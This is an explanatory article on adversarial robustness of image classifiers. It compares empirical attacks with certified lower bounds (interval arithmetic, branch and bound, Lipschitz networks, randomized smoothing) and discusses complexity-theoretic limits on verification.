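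In an earlier version of their study, Zhang and colleagues ran the attack in several stages. They mistakenly measured ε from the result of the previous stage instead of the original image, so the total change could be ten times the permitted size. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's developers, found the error. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the altered images and checking them with a separate program.

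*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) introduces AttackBench, which compares 102 attacks on nine networks under the same limit on computation. For each network and every ε, it records the accuracy that each attack leaves and finds the lowest. An attack's "optimality" score, from 0 to 100%, measures how close it comes to these lowest values.

The same attack can score very differently in different software. APGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD used in AutoAttack, scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one library and 26% in another. Cinà and colleagues attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss. A reader therefore can't judge how severe a test was from the attack's name alone.

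Optimality is relative to the best available attacks, so an attack could score 100% while missing the same adversarial examples as all the others. *SoundnessBench* (2024) includes networks with planted adversarial examples that both AutoAttack and PGD with 1,000 restarts miss.

Some tools look for warning signs before running compute-intensive attacks. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that one such check for misleading gradients was right in 92% of the cases it flagged. That figure does not measure how many cases the check missed.

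### Judging an evaluation like a proof

From their test, Zimmermann and colleagues argue more broadly that critics should be able to reject the evaluation of a defence without first finding adversarial examples. Similarly, a critic of a long proof that P ≠ NP can reply, "there is a flaw in your proof on line 9", without proving that P = NP. Zimmermann and colleagues say the default assumption should be that a defence is not robust, and that its developers should have to show otherwise.

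On both Mayo's account and the Bayesian calculation, a failed attack should barely change confidence in a defence if the attack had little chance of exposing a flaw. With a 4% chance of detection, failure would raise the probability that the defence is robust from 0.5 to only 0.51. The record of past defences also justifies starting well below 0.5. According to Zhang and colleagues, researchers have eventually broken every defence that lacked a proof, except those based on adversarial training.

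A flawed evaluation does not show that the defence is weak, as Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge. All 13 defences in their study were much less robust than published, but other researchers had broken 11 of them before the study began. The sample therefore cannot show how often a flawed evaluation conceals a weak defence.

A weak attack can still refute a robustness claim if it succeeds. Four of the improved attacks that broke defences in the study failed the binarization test themselves, but the adversarial examples they found were still valid.

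The comparison with proofs works only for rejecting an evaluation. An error-free proof establishes its theorem, but an error-free attack that finds every planted example can still miss an adversarial example elsewhere in the perturbation set.

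## How a certificate proves a lower bound

A certificate covers images that nobody has run through the model because it turns the pointwise claim into a claim about a single number, m. This is the lowest margin (the correct label's score minus the highest wrong label's score) anywhere in the perturbation set. Ignoring ties, the pointwise claim is true if and only if m is above zero. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) defines the verification problem this way.

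Calculating m exactly may take too long, but a proof needs only a number b that is certain to be no higher than m. If b is above zero, so is m, and the model is right about every image in the set. For the linear ballot classifier, whose total was 7 below the threshold and could rise by at most 6.3, b was 0.7. If b is zero or less, it doesn't show whether the model is right about every image, since m could still be above zero.

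### Interval bounds and splitting

Interval arithmetic is the simplest way to find such a bound for a ReLU network. It replaces every number in the calculation with a range, using three rules:

- To add two ranges, add their lower ends and add their upper ends.
- To multiply a range by a constant, multiply both ends, and swap them if the constant is negative.
- To apply a ReLU to a range, apply it to both ends.

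If a step's input ranges contain every value its inputs can take, its output range contains every value its output can take. The final range therefore contains every score that any image in the set can produce.

For example, suppose that a network has one input x, which can be anything from −1 to 1, and that its margin is

y = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

The claim to prove is that y is always above zero. One of the two ReLUs is always zero and the other equals |x|, so the formula simplifies to y = 1.5 − |x|, which is never lower than 0.5.

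Interval arithmetic does not use this simplification. Each ReLU can take values from 0 to 1, so the rules give a lower bound of 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5 and an upper bound of 1.5. Reaching −0.5 would require x to be 1 in one ReLU and −1 in the other. Interval arithmetic includes this case because it tracks the range of each ReLU but not that both depend on the same x.

Splitting the range of x at zero solves the problem:

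| Range of x | ReLU(x) | ReLU(−x) | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | −0.5 to 1.5 |
| −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.5 to 1.5 |

On each half, y is at least 0.5. The halves together cover every permitted x, so two short calculations prove the claim for infinitely many inputs.

The failed attempt on the whole range was not evidence of a counterexample. If we replace 1.5 with 0.8, interval arithmetic gives a range of −1.2 to 0.8. This also includes zero, but now the claim is false, since y is −0.2 at x = 1. In both cases the verifier only failed to find a proof. To refute the claim, someone has to find an input such as x = 1 and run the network on it.

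Splitting makes the bounds more precise but takes more time. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, describe the usual method, called branch and bound. The verifier applies a bound that is quick to compute to the whole problem, divides the problem if the bound is too low, and repeats this for each unproved part. The result depends on where the verifier cuts. A cut at x = 0.5 would leave the part from −1 to 0.5 with a lower bound of exactly 0, which is not quite enough. Many verifiers split on whether a ReLU is on or off. If 40 units could be either, there are up to 2⁴⁰ cases, or about 1.1 trillion, although good bounds usually eliminate many of them at once.

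A better bound can also make splitting unnecessary. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never exceeds the line (1 + x)/2, and ReLU(−x) never exceeds (1 − x)/2. The two lines add up to 1 for every x, so y is at least 0.5 without splitting. This works because the lines, unlike the ranges, still depend on x. The verifier that Melis and colleagues use, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds of this kind with branch and bound.

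### Sound and complete verifiers

In Szász and colleagues' definitions, a verifier can return "true", "false" or "unknown" for a claim. It is sound if every claim for which it returns "true" is true, and complete if it returns "true" for every true claim. Interval arithmetic without splitting is sound but not complete, as the example shows. Branch and bound can be both sound and complete for ReLU networks, which are linear once every unit is fixed as on or off.

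Neither property is much use alone. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound, and one that always answers "true" is complete. Szász and colleagues point out that an attack also becomes a complete verifier if its user treats every failure as proof of robustness. When no adversarial example exists, the attack finds none and the verifier correctly answers "true". But it also answers "true" whenever the attack misses an adversarial example, so it is not sound.

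In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) instead call a verifier complete if it supplies a counterexample whenever the claim is false. The two definitions agree for a sound verifier that always ends with either a proof or a counterexample.

### From proofs to certified accuracy

For each test image, let C be 1 if the model classifies the image correctly and a sound verifier has proved that the prediction stays the same throughout the perturbation set, and 0 otherwise. As before, R is 1 if the pointwise claim is true, and S is 1 if the model classifies the image correctly and no attack has succeeded.

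If C is 1, R must be 1. If C is 0, R can be either, because the verifier may have failed to prove a true claim. Combining this with the earlier result for attacks gives C ≤ R ≤ S for every image, and therefore

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy.

Proofs can be combined like attacks, except that they raise the lower bound on robust accuracy instead of reducing the upper bound. If two sound verifiers examine the same model, every image that either one proves robust counts towards certified accuracy, so adding a verifier can never reduce the lower bound. A verifier that proves nothing gives a valid but useless lower bound of 0%.

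Melis and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples, and it still classified 72.41% of the test images correctly under AutoAttack at ε = 2/255. But α,β-CROWN verified none of the first 10 images within its limit of 1,000 seconds. The network's certified accuracy is therefore close to zero, even though it may be robust on most of its images.

### Lipschitz bounds

Some networks are much easier to certify because of how they are built. A function has *Lipschitz constant* L if moving the input by a distance d never changes the output by more than L × d. If an image's margin is a single score y with a known constant L, no change smaller than y/L can reduce the score to zero. Brau and colleagues divide the margin by √2 × L instead when a network has a separate score for each label and distance is Euclidean.

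In the example, y = 1.5 − |x| has a Lipschitz constant of 1. At x = 0 the margin is 1.5, so it is at least 0.5 anywhere within a distance of 1. This bound is again exact, and computing it requires running the network only once.

The difficulty is finding L. A common method is to multiply the constants of the layers. In the example, the layer that turns x into the pair (x, −x) has constant √2, each ReLU has constant 1, and the layer that adds the results has constant √2. The product is 2, twice the true value. The bound is then 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, no better than interval arithmetic. In a deep network, such overestimates multiply from layer to layer.

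Designers of Lipschitz-bounded networks therefore restrict every layer to a Lipschitz constant of 1. They must also train the network to produce large margins, or its certificates will be correct but too small to be useful. Brau and colleagues note that robustness and certifiability are independent. A network that resists every attack may be impractical to certify, and a linear classifier with tiny margins is easy to fool even though it is easy to certify.

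### The best certified accuracies

Training for certification has raised the figures for ordinary ReLU networks too. One method includes the interval bounds in the training loss, so that the network learns weights that make the bounds tight. This usually makes it less accurate on unaltered images. AD-CERT, Melis and colleagues' method, also trains the network to give altered images roughly the same label probabilities that an adversarially trained "teacher" gives the originals.

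Their comparison on CIFAR-10 includes CC-DIST, another method with a teacher, from *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), and SortNet, an older Lipschitz-bounded design. Each cell shows certified accuracy, with accuracy on unaltered images in brackets:

| Method | ε = 2/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds alone | 55.99% (67.49%) | 35.28% (48.51%) |
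| SortNet | 56.94% (67.72%) | **40.39%** (54.84%) |
| CC-DIST | 64.60% (81.55%) | 35.52% (55.13%) |
| AD-CERT | **65.08%** (79.21%) | 35.84% (53.69%) |

At 2/255, AD-CERT has the highest figure, 65.08%, but leads CC-DIST by only 48 images in 10,000. At 8/255, none of the newer ReLU networks reaches SortNet's 40.39%. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* leaves this setting out of one of its comparisons because Lipschitz-based methods lead there. Some of these verifiers stop at a time limit, so a longer run might raise their figures a little.

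Training for certification still substantially lowers accuracy on unaltered images at the larger ε. AD-CERT's teacher at 8/255 classified 73.55% of these images correctly, almost 20 points more than the network trained for certification. The leading network under AutoAttack reaches 73.71% at the same ε, but that figure is an upper bound on its robust accuracy.

Records set under a limit on the total change to an image are not comparable with these. *LipNeXt* (2026) scales Lipschitz-bounded networks to billions of parameters and reports the best results on every measure it uses except CIFAR-10 at a total change of 108/255, where an older network leads with 49.0%.

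### Randomized smoothing

These methods need access to the network's weights, and most of them restrict its design. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) avoids both limitations by certifying a different classifier, the *smoothed classifier* g, which can be built from any classifier f. For an image x, g(x) is the label that f is most likely to return when random Gaussian noise is added to every pixel value of x.

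Let p be the probability that f returns this label, and σ the standard deviation of the noise. When p is above one half, Cohen and colleagues prove that g gives the same answer for every image within a total change of

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and R is 0.64.

The proof is based on the worst f that could have produced this value of p. Changing x by a distance d moves the cloud of noisy copies by d. Most of the cloud still overlaps with its old position, which limits how quickly the share of copies with the original label can fall. Cohen and colleagues show that it falls fastest if f has a flat boundary at right angles to the movement. In that case, a shift of 0.5 reduces the share from 90% to 61%, and a shift of 0.64 reduces it to 50%. For any other f with the same p, the share after the same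 shift is at least as high.

The certificate applies to g, not to the original classifier f, so it doesn't cover a system that deploys f without the noise. It can hold even if f misclassifies x and many images near it, as long as f gives the right label to most of the noisy copies.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from 100,000 noisy copies. Suppose f gives the same label to 95,000 of them. Using 95% for p would give a radius of 0.82 at σ = 0.5, but the true p might be slightly lower. They therefore use a lower confidence limit, about 94.8% here, which gives 0.81. With this limit, the procedure returns too large a radius with a probability of at most 0.1%, or up to 10 false certificates on average over a test set of 10,000 images.

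So this proof includes an inference from a sample. The theorem is deductive, but one of its premises is a statement about a probability, which no finite number of runs can verify. The inference is still much safer than concluding from random samples that f is robust. We learned almost nothing about the linear ballot classifier from sampling, because the samples were very unlikely to include the rare exceptions. Such exceptions don't matter for g, because its answer depends only on how f classifies most of the noisy copies. The researchers also generate the noise themselves, so they know its distribution and can calculate the risk of error.

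The certified radius can also be far too small. If f gives every image the same label, g never changes its answer. All 100,000 copies agree, but that sample can't rule out a p as low as 99.993%, so the certified radius is only about 3.8σ.

With this method, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of a sample of 500 ImageNet photographs for total changes below 0.5. Each photograph took 110 seconds to certify. Classifying an image with g also requires sampling noisy copies of it, and the program abstains when the vote is too close. In one ImageNet test, it abstained on 12% of images when it sampled 100 noisy copies of each, and on 1% when it sampled 10,000.

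### CLEVER and Goodfellow's objection

Sampling can also produce a number that looks like a certificate but isn't one. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) starts from a valid theorem. If the margin has Lipschitz constant L in a region around an image, the smallest change that fools the model is at least the image's margin divided by L, or the distance to the edge of the region if that is smaller.

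L, the steepest slope in the region, is hard to calculate for many networks. Weng and colleagues estimated it to compute a score called CLEVER. They measured the slope at many random points in batches, recorded the steepest slope in each batch, and fitted those values with a distribution from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. They used the fitted curve to estimate the steepest slope that a larger sample might contain. The score is the margin divided by this estimate.

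If the estimate of L is too low, the score is too high, and a change smaller than the score may fool the model. Estimating a bound therefore does not prove it, as Goodfellow (2018) points out in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*.

Goodfellow's counterexample puts a rounding step in front of a fragile network. Rounding makes the output change only in steps, so the gradients at random points are almost certainly all zero, and CLEVER gives the network an extremely high robustness score. The rounding also defeats gradient attacks, but the network is still easy to fool in other ways.

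A staircase has no Lipschitz constant, so the theorem does not apply to it. Goodfellow therefore replaced the jumps with very steep ramps, which do have one. Suppose the ramps take up a millionth of the range of a single input. A thousand random points have only about a 0.1% chance of including one on a ramp, where the slope is about a million times that of the original network. A bound calculated from the true L would be tiny but valid.

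CLEVER's developers replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) that CLEVER is meant for people who know how their network works. These people can ignore the rounding step when they calculate slopes, since rounding barely changes the image. The developers tested this on 100 ImageNet photographs, using a network that rounded each colour to eight levels. For the most likely wrong label, the average score was 0.102 with the rounding step and 0.142 without it, so rounding no longer made the network look more robust.

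This answers the staircase example but not the general objection, because it works only if the user knows what is hiding the slopes. Goodfellow had warned that numerical errors can hide them without anyone noticing. The developers also observed that their scores were smaller than the changes C&W needed to fool the network. A true lower bound must pass this check, but many overestimates of the smallest change would pass it too, because C&W may not have found that change.

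CLEVER and randomized smoothing both rely on random samples, but only smoothing has a proven limit, for any network, on how often its result is wrong. CLEVER would need a similar guarantee that its estimate of L is rarely too low, but a finite sample of slopes cannot provide one for an arbitrary network.

### What certification is worth

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, defend certification as a way out of the cycle of defences and stronger attacks. Certified accuracy remains a valid lower bound on accuracy under any later attack that stays within ε. They assume the correct label is the same throughout each perturbation set.

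Mangal and colleagues also describe a use that does not depend on the test set. A deployed model can try to certify each image it receives and refuse to answer if certification fails. Suppose an attacker has altered an image x by at most ε to produce x′, and the model certifies that its answer is constant within ε of x′. The original x lies within that distance, so the certificate shows, without the model receiving x, that the attack did not change the answer. This partly answers Carlini and colleagues' complaint that certificates for test images do not extend to later ones. However, an attacker may be able to make the model refuse. The certificate must also be quick to calculate, which is why Mangal and colleagues favour Lipschitz-bounded networks.

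Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that users will expect more than certificates provide. A certificate shows that the answer is stable, not that it is correct. Their example is a classifier that always gives the same label, so every image gets a certificate even though most of the answers may be wrong. An image that someone has already attacked can also get a certificate.

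That last point is consistent with Mangal and colleagues' guarantee, which holds when the certified distance is at least as large as the attacker's limit. Take the network y = 1.5 − |x| again, let x be any number, and let the model answer "A" when y is above zero and "B" otherwise. An attacker moves x from 1.2 to 2.2, which changes the answer from "A" to "B". At 2.2 the margin in favour of "B" is 0.7, so the model can correctly certify that its answer is stable for changes smaller than 0.7. The original input is 1.0 away, outside that range. If the model had been set to answer only with a certificate for changes of up to 1.0, it would have given no answer at 2.2. Cullen and colleagues, however, doubt that real attackers observe such limits.

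The objection about correctness does not affect certified accuracy, because researchers know the labels of the test images and count only correct answers. In use, nobody has the labels, and a certificate for a wrong answer looks the same as one for a correct answer.

Cullen and colleagues also warn that a certificate for one kind of change may give little protection against another, such as a small rotation. Even a limit on the Euclidean distance between two images can differ greatly from a limit on the change to each pixel value. A standard ImageNet input has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. If every value moves by the same amount, a Euclidean distance of 0.5 lets each one move by only 0.5/√150,528, or about a third of a grey level. Cohen and colleagues' certificates at that distance therefore do not cover images in which every value has moved by one grey level.

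Mangal and colleagues accept that real attackers may ignore distance limits, but consider robustness within those limits a minimum requirement for safety-critical uses. They doubt that anyone can define "looks the same to a person" precisely enough to prove anything about it. A distance limit at least gives the verifier something definite to prove.

Cullen and colleagues reply to a similar argument, that partial protection is better than none. They fear that the word "guarantee" will lead users to neglect other precautions, and that certificates "may provide more security theater than actual security". They support this mainly by comparing certificates with privacy guarantees, which companies can turn into advertising, rather than by citing cases where a certificate misled someone. Szász and colleagues raise a separate problem, that most proofs apply to a network computed in exact arithmetic,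 while the deployed version rounds its results.

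## The undecided inputs between the two bounds

Even the best attacks and verifiers leave some test images undecided. The model reads the original correctly, no attack has found an adversarial example, and no verifier has produced a certificate. In the earlier notation, S is 1 and C is 0 for these images, so

undecided share = empirical robust accuracy − certified accuracy.

Robust accuracy equals certified accuracy plus the share of images that are undecided but in fact robust, so it can lie anywhere between the two bounds.

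### Timeouts on six certified networks

Konstantin Kaulen measured the share of undecided inputs on six networks for a VNN-COMP 2026 benchmark. According to Ladner and colleagues, Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Kaulen had trained all six networks for certification, using a loss that combines adversarial examples with interval bounds.

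| Images and ε | Network | Certified | Timed out | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04% to 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28% to 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49% to 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60% to 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 27.81% | 2.36% | 27.81% to 30.17% |
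| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 28.35% | 4.01% | 28.35% to 32.36% |

The upper end of each range is the certified accuracy plus the timeouts. This is correct only if every run that finished in time either proved or refuted the claim. Kaulen's sorting of the results implies this, because each image went into one of three running-time categories or the timeouts, and there was no category for runs that stopped early without an answer.

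In total, α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 images, or 4.99%. Run one after another, those attempts would take about 35 days.

At 2/255, CNN-7's certified accuracy is almost six points higher than the wide network's, but CNN-7 isn't necessarily more robust. The wide network classifies 85.37% of the unaltered images correctly, and CNN-7 classifies 83.54% correctly. Subtracting the certified and timed-out images from these leaves the images that α,β-CROWN refuted, 1,076 for the wide network and 1,092 for CNN-7. The wide network's certified accuracy is therefore lower because more of its images timed out. If the same fraction of timed-out images were robust in both networks, the wide network would be more robust whenever that fraction was above about 74%.

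The ranges also overlap in the other two pairs, even at 8/255, where each range is less than 1.4 points wide. These results do not show which network is more robust in any of the three pairs.

### Networks trained only against attacks

The undecided share can be far larger when a network isn't trained for certification. Melis and colleagues' adversarially trained network has the same seven-layer design as CNN-7 and kept 72.41% accuracy under AutoAttack at 2/255, but α,β-CROWN certified none of the 10 images they tried. Ten is a small sample, but if α,β-CROWN could certify a quarter of the test images, it would fail on all of ten random ones only about 6% of the time. The certified share is probably below 25%, which puts the undecided share above 47%.

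For another network, CNN-B-Adv, researchers have published both bounds on the same images. Its name marks it as adversarially trained, and *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) describes the set of seven networks it belongs to as predominantly so. At 2/255, PGD left 65.0% of 200 CIFAR-10 images correctly classified. The paper compares how many of the 200 each of four verifiers could prove:

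| Verifier | Certified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|
| ERAN | 38.0% | 27.0% |
| β-CROWN | 47.5% | 17.5% |
| GCP-CROWN | 49.0% | 16.0% |
| BICCOS | 54.5% | 10.5% |

BICCOS, the paper's own method, tries to use each case it closes to rule out others. Suppose it has proved that no counterexample exists when 12 particular ReLUs are fixed as on or off. It then checks whether fewer of those settings, say five, are enough for the proof. If they are, it can rule out every other case that includes the same five.

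Successive attacks lowered the upper bound for the unchanged TRADES network, whereas successive verifiers raised the lower bound for CNN-B-Adv. CNN-B-Adv's upper bound comes from PGD alone, so a stronger attack might lower it and reduce the undecided share.

A lower bound also depends on how someone runs the verifier. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) reran BICCOS on the same network and certified 51.0% of the images, seven fewer images than the original run's 54.5%. Its own method reached 51.5%. If the original run was sound, 54.5% remains the better lower bound, but someone who read only the later paper would put the undecided share at 13.5%.

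Factors other than training can also widen the gap. CNN-A-Adv, a smaller network from the same set, has an upper bound of 50.0%, and BICCOS certified 49.0%, which leaves two of the 200 images undecided.

### Why some networks are harder to certify

Unlike training for certification, adversarial training does not directly optimize the bounds that a verifier later computes, so those bounds can be very loose even if the network resists attack. Maleki and colleagues (2026) add in *Cascading Robustness Verification* that a network trained for one kind of bound may still do poorly with a verifier that uses another.

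A small example shows that the difficulty can lie in how a network computes its answer, not in what the answer is. Let x be any number from −1 to 1, and compare two formulas for the margin:

- ReLU(x + 2) − x − 1.7
- ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − x + 0.3

Both formulas equal 0.3 for every x, so both networks are robust. In the upper formula the ReLU is always on, so a verifier can replace it with x + 2 and get 0.3 immediately. In the lower formula either ReLU may be on or off. A verifier that uses straight-line bounds takes ReLU(x) to be at least x/2 and ReLU(−x) to be at most (1 − x)/2. These bounds give a margin of at least −0.2, which does not prove robustness, so the verifier has to split the range.

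Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen use this effect deliberately in Relusplitter, another VNN-COMP 2026 benchmark. Their program rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more ReLUs that could be either on or off. Robust accuracy stays the same, but the claims become harder to verify.

Using several verifiers can recover some of the lost certificates. In one test on handwritten digits by Maleki and colleagues, the upper bound was 48%. A fast verifier proved 14% of the images robust, and a slower one with tighter bounds proved 22%. Running the slower verifier only on images that the fast one could not prove raised the certified share to 36% and took 72 minutes in total, compared with 156 for the slower verifier alone. In theory the slower verifier should have proved every image the fast one did, but on some images its calculation never reached an answer.

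### Short witnesses and the classes NP and coNP

Better verifiers shrink the undecided share, but complexity theory gives a reason to doubt that any method can always eliminate it with a reasonable amount of computation. The theory classifies yes-or-no questions by how fast the work of answering them grows with their length. Here the question consists of a network, an image and ε, written out in full. If its length is n, the work is *polynomial* if it grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ, eventually overtakes every fixed power.

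Three classes matter here:

- **P** contains the questions that a program can answer in polynomial time.
- **NP** contains the questions for which every "yes" has a *witness*, a short piece of evidence that a program can check in polynomial time.
- **coNP** contains the questions for which every "no" has such a witness.

Deciding whether a perturbation set contains an adversarial example is in NP, because the adversarial example is a witness that is quick to check. Deciding whether the model is robust at the image is the same problem with the yes and no answers swapped, so it is in coNP.

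A question is *NP-complete* if it is in NP and every other question in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. A fast method for one NP-complete question would therefore give a fast method for all of them. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that, together with its output, satisfies a given list of linear conditions. Marro and Lombardi showed that this remains true for the special case of adversarial examples.

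### Turning a logical formula into a classifier

Marro and Lombardi's proof starts from Boolean satisfiability, a standard NP-complete question. A Boolean formula joins true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not", and the question is whether any choice of values makes the whole formula true. Their construction turns a formula into an image and a network:

1. Give each variable one pixel. A value above ½ means "true", and any other value means "false".
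2. Set every pixel of the original image to ½ and let ε be ½. The perturbation set then contains every possible image, and so every choice of true and false.
3. Build a ReLU network that evaluates the formula. It answers 1 if the formula is true for the image's pixels and the image is not the original, and 0 otherwise.

ReLUs can compute the logical operations. For values that are already 0 or 1, "not a" is 1 − a, "a and b" is max(0, a + b − 1), and "a or b" is 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b). Two more ReLUs turn a pixel value into a 0 or a 1 by forming a ramp that rises from 0 to 1 between ½ and the next value a pixel can take.

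The network outputs 0 on the original image. An adversarial example is an image on which it outputs 1, and one exists if and only if some choice of values makes the formula true. A fast, error-free test for adversarial examples would therefore also solve satisfiability quickly.

The formula "(a or b) and (not a or not b)" is true when exactly one variable is true. The image with pixel values 1 and 0 makes it true, so that image is an adversarial example. If we add "(a or not b) and (not a or b)", no choice of values satisfies all four conditions, so the network outputs 0 everywhere and is robust. Showing this means ruling out all four combinations of true and false. With 100 variables, there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ combinations. Many formulas allow shortcuts, but nobody knows one that works for every formula.

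Edoardo Manino used the same translation to turn 100 random formulas, half of them satisfiable, into small ReLU networks for VNN-COMP. Because Manino knew the right answer for each one in advance, the organizers can use them to catch verifiers that give wrong answers.

### Proof length instead of an unlimited domain

Finding adversarial examples is NP-complete, so deciding that there are none is coNP-complete, as Marro and Lombardi point out. If every true robustness claim for a ReLU network had a polynomial-length proof that a program could check in polynomial time, the robustness question would be in NP as well as coNP. Every other question in coNP can be translated into it, so all of them would be in NP too, and the two classes would be the same. Most complexity theorists believe that NP and coNP differ, though nobody has proved it. If they do, then in any proof system that a program can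 check quickly, some true robustness claims have no short proof.

A false pointwise claim always has a short refutation. A true one always has a proof, but the shortest proof may be exponentially long. For pointwise claims, this difference in length takes the place of Popper's asymmetry, which requires an unlimited number of cases. Marro and Lombardi's theorem assumes that every input fits into a fixed number of bits, as ordinary digital images do, so the perturbation set is finite. The theorem shows that deciding whether a claim is true is hard even then.

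A follower of Popper might reply that the length of a proof is only a practical obstacle, which Popper considered irrelevant. Proof length is a weaker barrier than the one facing a law of nature, because enough computing time would overcome it. But the barrier doesn't depend on the speed of today's computers. If NP and coNP differ, as is conjectured, then for any polynomial limit on length, some true claims have only longer proofs. The conjecture is unproved, whereas Popper's argument needs only elementary logic.

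### How much the theorem explains

NP-completeness describes how the work grows over all possible networks, including ones built to encode a difficult formula. Marro and Lombardi acknowledge that they chose their networks without asking whether training would ever produce them. The theorem therefore doesn't show that any particular undecided image is hard, and another minute of computation might have settled some of the 2,994 timeouts.

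Many networks are easy to certify. α,β-CROWN decided 95% of the images in Kaulen's test within the time limit. Fast methods always work for some restricted designs. Marro and Lombardi cite a 2019 result by Awasthi and colleagues for classifiers that compare a quadratic formula with a threshold. A polynomial-time algorithm either proves such a classifier robust or finds an adversarial example.

New methods can also close gaps that earlier verifiers left open. When the limit applies to the total change in an image, *SDP-CROWN* (2025) reports certified accuracies close to the PGD upper bound on nearly all the networks it tested, while several older verifiers fell far short. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) tightens these bounds further and certifies more than three times as many images as BICCOS on CNN-A-Adv. Much of that network's undecided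 share was therefore due to the earlier verifiers, not to a need for long proofs.

The theorem also gives attackers no advantage in searching. A program that could always decide quickly whether an adversarial example exists could also decide quickly whether the network is robust, by reversing its answer. Attackers are guaranteed an advantage only in checking. An adversarial example is never larger than the original image, but a verifier's proof of robustness, which another program can check, may be enormous.

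In practice, refuting a robustness claim seems to need less sophisticated tools than proving one. In VNN-COMP 2026's main track, the winner, α,β-CROWN, found 1,182 violations and proved 1,982 properties. SuperSimple, which finished ninth of 13, found 85% as many violations (1,007) but proved only 27% as many properties (544). The comparison is rough because SuperSimple entered fewer benchmarks, and some benchmarks leave out images that a basic verifier can certify.

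### Finding robust weights

So far the network has been fixed. A developer has a harder task, which is to find weights that make a network robust. For a single image x, the question is whether

∃θ ∀x′ ∈ B(x): f_θ(x′) = f_θ(x),

where θ stands for the network's adjustable parameters and f_θ is the classifier they produce. In words, is there a choice of parameters for which no permitted change alters the answer?

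Marro and Lombardi proved that this question is complete for the class Σ₂ᴾ ("sigma-two-P"), which contains questions of the form "is there a short u such that, for every short v, some quickly checkable condition holds?" Σ₂ᴾ includes all of NP and coNP, and most complexity theorists believe it is larger than both. A proposed θ is not a quickly checkable witness, because checking it means deciding whether the resulting network is robust, which is itself a coNP-complete question.

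The proof extends the construction from satisfiability. The formula now has two groups of variables, one set by the network's parameters and the other by the pixels. The network is robust if the parameters make the formula false whatever the pixels are.

A network with every weight set to zero always returns the same answer, so it is perfectly robust but useless. The question in the theorem can therefore include a rule about which parameters are acceptable. In the proof, the only acceptable parameters are 0 and 1.

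Marro and Lombardi offer the result as a reason attackers keep breaking new defences. It fits that record, but no one has shown that the developers of those defences faced worst-case problems. Marro and Lombardi also list simpler advantages for attackers, who can study the finished model and concentrate on one input at a time, while defenders have to protect many inputs without losing too much accuracy.

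Developers can also reduce the number of undecided inputs by searching only for weights that are easy to certify. Kaulen's CNN-7 is provably robust on about two-thirds of the CIFAR-10 test images at 2/255. At 8/255 the same approach leaves few images undecided, but the network correctly classifies only 57.19% of unaltered images.

### Checking each input at prediction time

Marro and Lombardi also describe a defence, Counter-Attack, that turns the difficulty against the attacker. It leaves the classifier as it is and checks each input when it arrives:

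1. Run an exact attack, one that always finds an adversarial example if there is one within ε of the input.
2. If the attack succeeds, flag the input and pass it to a person or a slower system.
3. If it fails, return the classifier's answer.

This works for the same reason as Mangal and colleagues' rule of answering only with a certificate. If an attacker changes the answer by moving x to a point x′ at most ε away, the exact attack on x′ succeeds because it can move x′ back to x, so Counter-Attack flags x′.

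For example, the earlier network y = 1.5 − |x| answers "A" when y is above zero and "B" otherwise, so its answer changes at x = 1.5. With ε = 0.5, Counter-Attack therefore flags every input from 1.0 to 2.0. An attacker who moves x from 1.2 to 1.6 changes the answer to "B", but Counter-Attack flags the new input. To get an unflagged "B", the attacker has to move x past 2.0, a change of more than 0.8. However, Counter-Attack also flags the unaltered input 1.2.

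An attacker who may change the input by more than ε must find an x′ that gets the wrong answer, with every input within ε of x′ getting that same answer. Deciding whether such an x′ exists is again an exists-for-all question, and Marro and Lombardi proved that it is Σ₂ᴾ-complete. The defender only has to answer an NP-complete question for each input, so in the worst case fooling the defence is harder than running it. Marro and Lombardi expect fooling it to be easy in practice if the attacker's limit is much larger than ε, as it is in the one-input example.

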